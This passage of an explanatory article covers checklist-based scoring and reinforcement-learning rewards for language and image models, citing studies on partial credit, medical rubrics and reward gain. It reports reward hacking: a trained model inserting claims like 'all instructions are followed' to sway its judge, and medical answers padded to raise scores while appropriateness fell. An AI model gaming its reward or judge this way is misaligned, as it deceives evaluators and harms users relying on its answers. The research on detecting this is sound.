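The broken program scores higher under the 70% weight, the one that best matched the arena's ranking of models. That weight may help predict which model people will prefer over thousands of tasks, but it is a bad rule for choosing between two programs, because few people want neatly formatted code that doesn't work.

Averaging also rewards agents for doing nothing, because an agent that makes no changes obeys every instruction to leave certain files alone. On SWE-Shield's harder set, 36.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's patches failed the tests but satisfied every applicable constraint, and an average would give all of them substantial credit.

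Code should therefore get credit for meeting constraints only if it works, at least when someone needs code that is ready to use. Violations still need to be recorded when the code fails, because an agent that deletes a customer's data has done harm whether or not its patch works. Meeting some constraints should also be a condition for credit. A patch that breaks a public interface other programs rely on is unacceptable even if it passes the functional tests, whereas a line one character over the length limit is easy to fix.

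Using tests as a gate makes errors in them more harmful, because one unfair test gives a valid solution a score of zero. Evaluators should first try the tests on several different valid solutions, and have a person review a sample of the rejected code.

Comparing how often models' working patches meet the constraints has a different problem, because each model is scored on a different set of tasks. GPT-4o mini's rate in SWE-Gate is based on only 28 patches, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose partly because fewer of its patches worked. The share of all tasks that pass both kinds of test avoids this problem, and He and colleagues use it as their main score. Reporting the functional pass rate as well shows whether a model fails more tasks because its code doesn't work or because working code violates the constraints.

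## What happens when the score becomes a training reward

A developer can use a checklist score to train a model as well as to test it, but the model may then learn to exploit scoring errors that barely affect a ranking.

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several responses to the same request and a judge scores each one. A common method called GRPO then compares each score, or reward, with the others in the group:

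advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four recall notices that meet 3, 4, 4 and 5 of the six constraints. If the reward is the share of constraints met, the model learns to write notices more like the last one. If the reward is all-or-nothing, all four notices get zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this problem in a 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix real software bugs. The model succeeded so rarely that nearly every group of responses got only zeros.

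### Whether partial credit helps

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, trained three small models with each kind of reward and tested them on seven benchmarks, counting only responses that met every constraint. The averaged reward did better in 17 of the 21 comparisons, but never by more than 2.8 points.

The paper's own method beat both rewards in all 21. It takes some of the failed responses and removes the unmet constraints from the request. Response A, which has no deadline, becomes a perfect answer to a request that doesn't ask for one. The model can then learn from a clear success, rather than from a score in which met constraints offset unmet ones.

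He et al. got a different result when they trained Llama 4 Maverick with checklists and tested it on AdvancedIF. The model's average pass rate was 51.4% before training, 58.1% after training with an all-or-nothing reward, and 53.6% after training with partial credit for the share of criteria met. Maverick could already pass about half of these tests, so it probably had plenty of complete successes to learn from. However, partial credit did better on conversations with earlier instructions (64.4% against 56.4%).

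Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how partial credit can slow learning. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, the push towards an output depends on how often the model already produces it:

push = probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model writes a notice with the wrong date 30% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and a perfect notice 1% of the time, for a reward of 1. Everything else it writes gets zero, so the average reward is 0.16. The push towards each notice is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.30 × 0.34, or 0.102, for the flawed notice and 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, for the perfect one. The flawed notice gets about 12 times the push and can crowd out the perfect one for a long time. If the flawed notice earned nothing, only the perfect one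 would get a positive push.

Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on pairs of constraints from IFBench. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When it initially met them about equally often, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but learned neither with the all-or-nothing reward. The better reward therefore depends on what the model can already do.

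A reward can also give credit for near misses on a single constraint. *ScopeIF* (2026) does this, but meeting one more constraint always earns more than any near miss. A notice of 82 words would earn more than one of 120, but both would earn less than a notice that met the same other constraints and kept to the word limit. Meeting the word limit can still make up for a wrong deadline.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

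*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effects of compensation by training models to answer medical questions. Each training question had a checklist, typically with 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers then tested the models for coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on a detailed checklist for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The same AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

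Training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two AI judges that were not given a checklist preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they gave a clear verdict.

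To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, a change no larger than a harmless paraphrase caused. A response could therefore omit the key advice, mention one more item and earn a higher reward.

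The researchers then kept the criteria fixed and changed how they turned the judge's verdicts into a reward. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what the patient should do next. A group got credit only if the response met every criterion in it. On the recall notice, a group containing the deadline and its bold type would get no credit if the response put the wrong date in bold. In another version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score.

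Their proposed remedy, ProRubric, goes further than grouping. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. These are the average results from three training runs of each version:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
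| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the loss, and tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. These results are good evidence that adding up separate verdicts caused part of the decline.

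This can't explain the whole loss in appropriateness, because even ProRubric scored 17 points below the untrained model. The paper's explanation for the rest is compensation between groups. But a version of ProRubric with only one group, where no such compensation is possible, scored almost the same (36.9), so much of the remaining loss must have another cause.

One likely cause is that the checklists didn't penalize irrelevant material. When the researchers added a criterion requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. But for the weighted sum, adding it helped nearly as much as grouping the criteria did.

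*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already attributed a similar decline to missing criteria. In its experiments, judges with a checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the untrained model. Training with a stronger judge reduced exploitation of wrong verdicts, such as credit for partly met criteria, but didn't help with faults the checklist left out.

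The weighted sum's effect on answers varied by field. On a separate test with four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about three points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too. The experiments covered only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and AI judges assessed the answers. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another.

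Models can also learn to influence the judge directly. In early training runs by He and colleagues, the model added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The researchers then trained a more accurate judge and added two criteria to every checklist, one against such statements and one against responses that stop mid-sentence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes the more general defence of leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. Responses to the same request are still scored on the same criteria at that step, but the model can't rely on a fixed template to satisfy the list.

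### When equal weights have unequal effects

Some judges give each criterion a graded score based on their confidence that the response meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can then have unequal effects on the reward. The paper defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for those that don't. The gain is large when the judge clearly separates responses that meet the criterion from those that don't.

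Suppose a judge recognises three bullet points easily but is less sure about formal tone or indirect references to the supplier. In this example, a failed criterion scores zero, a met one scores its reward gain, and the reward is the average of the three scores:

| Criterion | Reward gain | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Formal tone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
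| No mention of the supplier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Draft 1 meets two criteria and Draft 2 meets only one, but training would favour Draft 2. Yes/no verdicts don't remove the problem, because a judge can make more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

The obvious remedy, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, can make the judge's rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried it using the correct labels, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because rescaling also magnifies the judge's errors. In the example, dividing the scores for tone by 0.3 would more than triple their random errors.

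Capping extreme scores worked better. Fan and colleagues calculated an upper and a lower limit from the scores in each group, which raised the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.2%. They also trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with a stronger model as the judge. Training on the original scores raised Mistral-7B's result on the benchmark WritingBench from 43.3 to 45.8, while training on capped scores raised it to 52.2.

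Even with capping, a response can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several minor ones. Fan and colleagues count a ranking as correct when responses that meet more criteria come first, so a notice whose only fault is a wrong deadline should outrank one with the right deadline and two minor faults. Their method makes the reward a more accurate count of the criteria met, but someone still has to decide whether that count is the right goal.

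### Training image generators to please and to obey

A developer can train an image model to follow the prompt, to produce images people prefer, or both. Ban and colleagues compared these choices, using their checklist with dependencies to score faithfulness to the prompt and reward models trained on human preferences to score what people prefer. One of those reward models, HPSv3, was trained on about a million comparisons between images.

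Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the preference score HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but cut faithfulness by about 14%. Training it on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by 8% but improved neither of the two preference scores measured. These are relative changes, measured on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

Combining the rewards is harder than adding them up, because they can vary by different amounts. If checklist scores within a group typically differ by 0.2 and preference scores by 0.01, the checklist will decide almost everything. Ban and colleagues therefore normalised each reward within the group before adding them:

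combined advantage = (checklist score − its average) / its standard deviation + (preference score − its average) / its standard deviation

They tested this on another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with a different preference model called PickScore:

| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | Change in faithfulness | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness alone | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both, normalised | +10.5% | +3.5% |

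Training on PickScore alone reduced faithfulness by 1.1%. The combined reward improved both measures and raised faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone. The gain also appeared on Arena-T2I Hard. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not the training judge, scored FLUX.1-dev there at 0.446 before training and 0.529 afterwards.

Combining the two rewards seems to matter more than normalising them. An AI judge preferred the normalised version to a plain weighted sum only 51.3% of the time. Dependencies made a larger difference, since a Stable Diffusion model trained without them won only 45.8% of its comparisons with the full version.

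A preference reward doesn't always reduce faithfulness. Training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv3 alone raised the model's score on Arena-T2I Hard from 0.446 to 0.468, although the same reward lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 0.328 to 0.281.

### Scores used only for evaluation

Evaluators who never train a model can still run into these problems, because the developer of the model they are testing may have trained it on checklists. The medical models' coverage rose on HealthBench even though they were trained on different checklists, so new questions of the same kind may not reveal the damage. A better safeguard is to have people who haven't seen the checklist judge each response in a sample as a whole, and to investigate if their verdicts and the checklist scores move in opposite directions.

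The training results don't show that an average is a bad way to compare models that weren't trained to increase it. They also don't show whether an all-or-nothing score is suitable for testing, where no model has to learn from it.

A score's accuracy at ranking existing responses is also a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models and compared each reward model's ranking accuracy with the improvement it produced. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer choosing a reward should therefore try it in a short training run and check the new responses with a measure that wasn't used in training.
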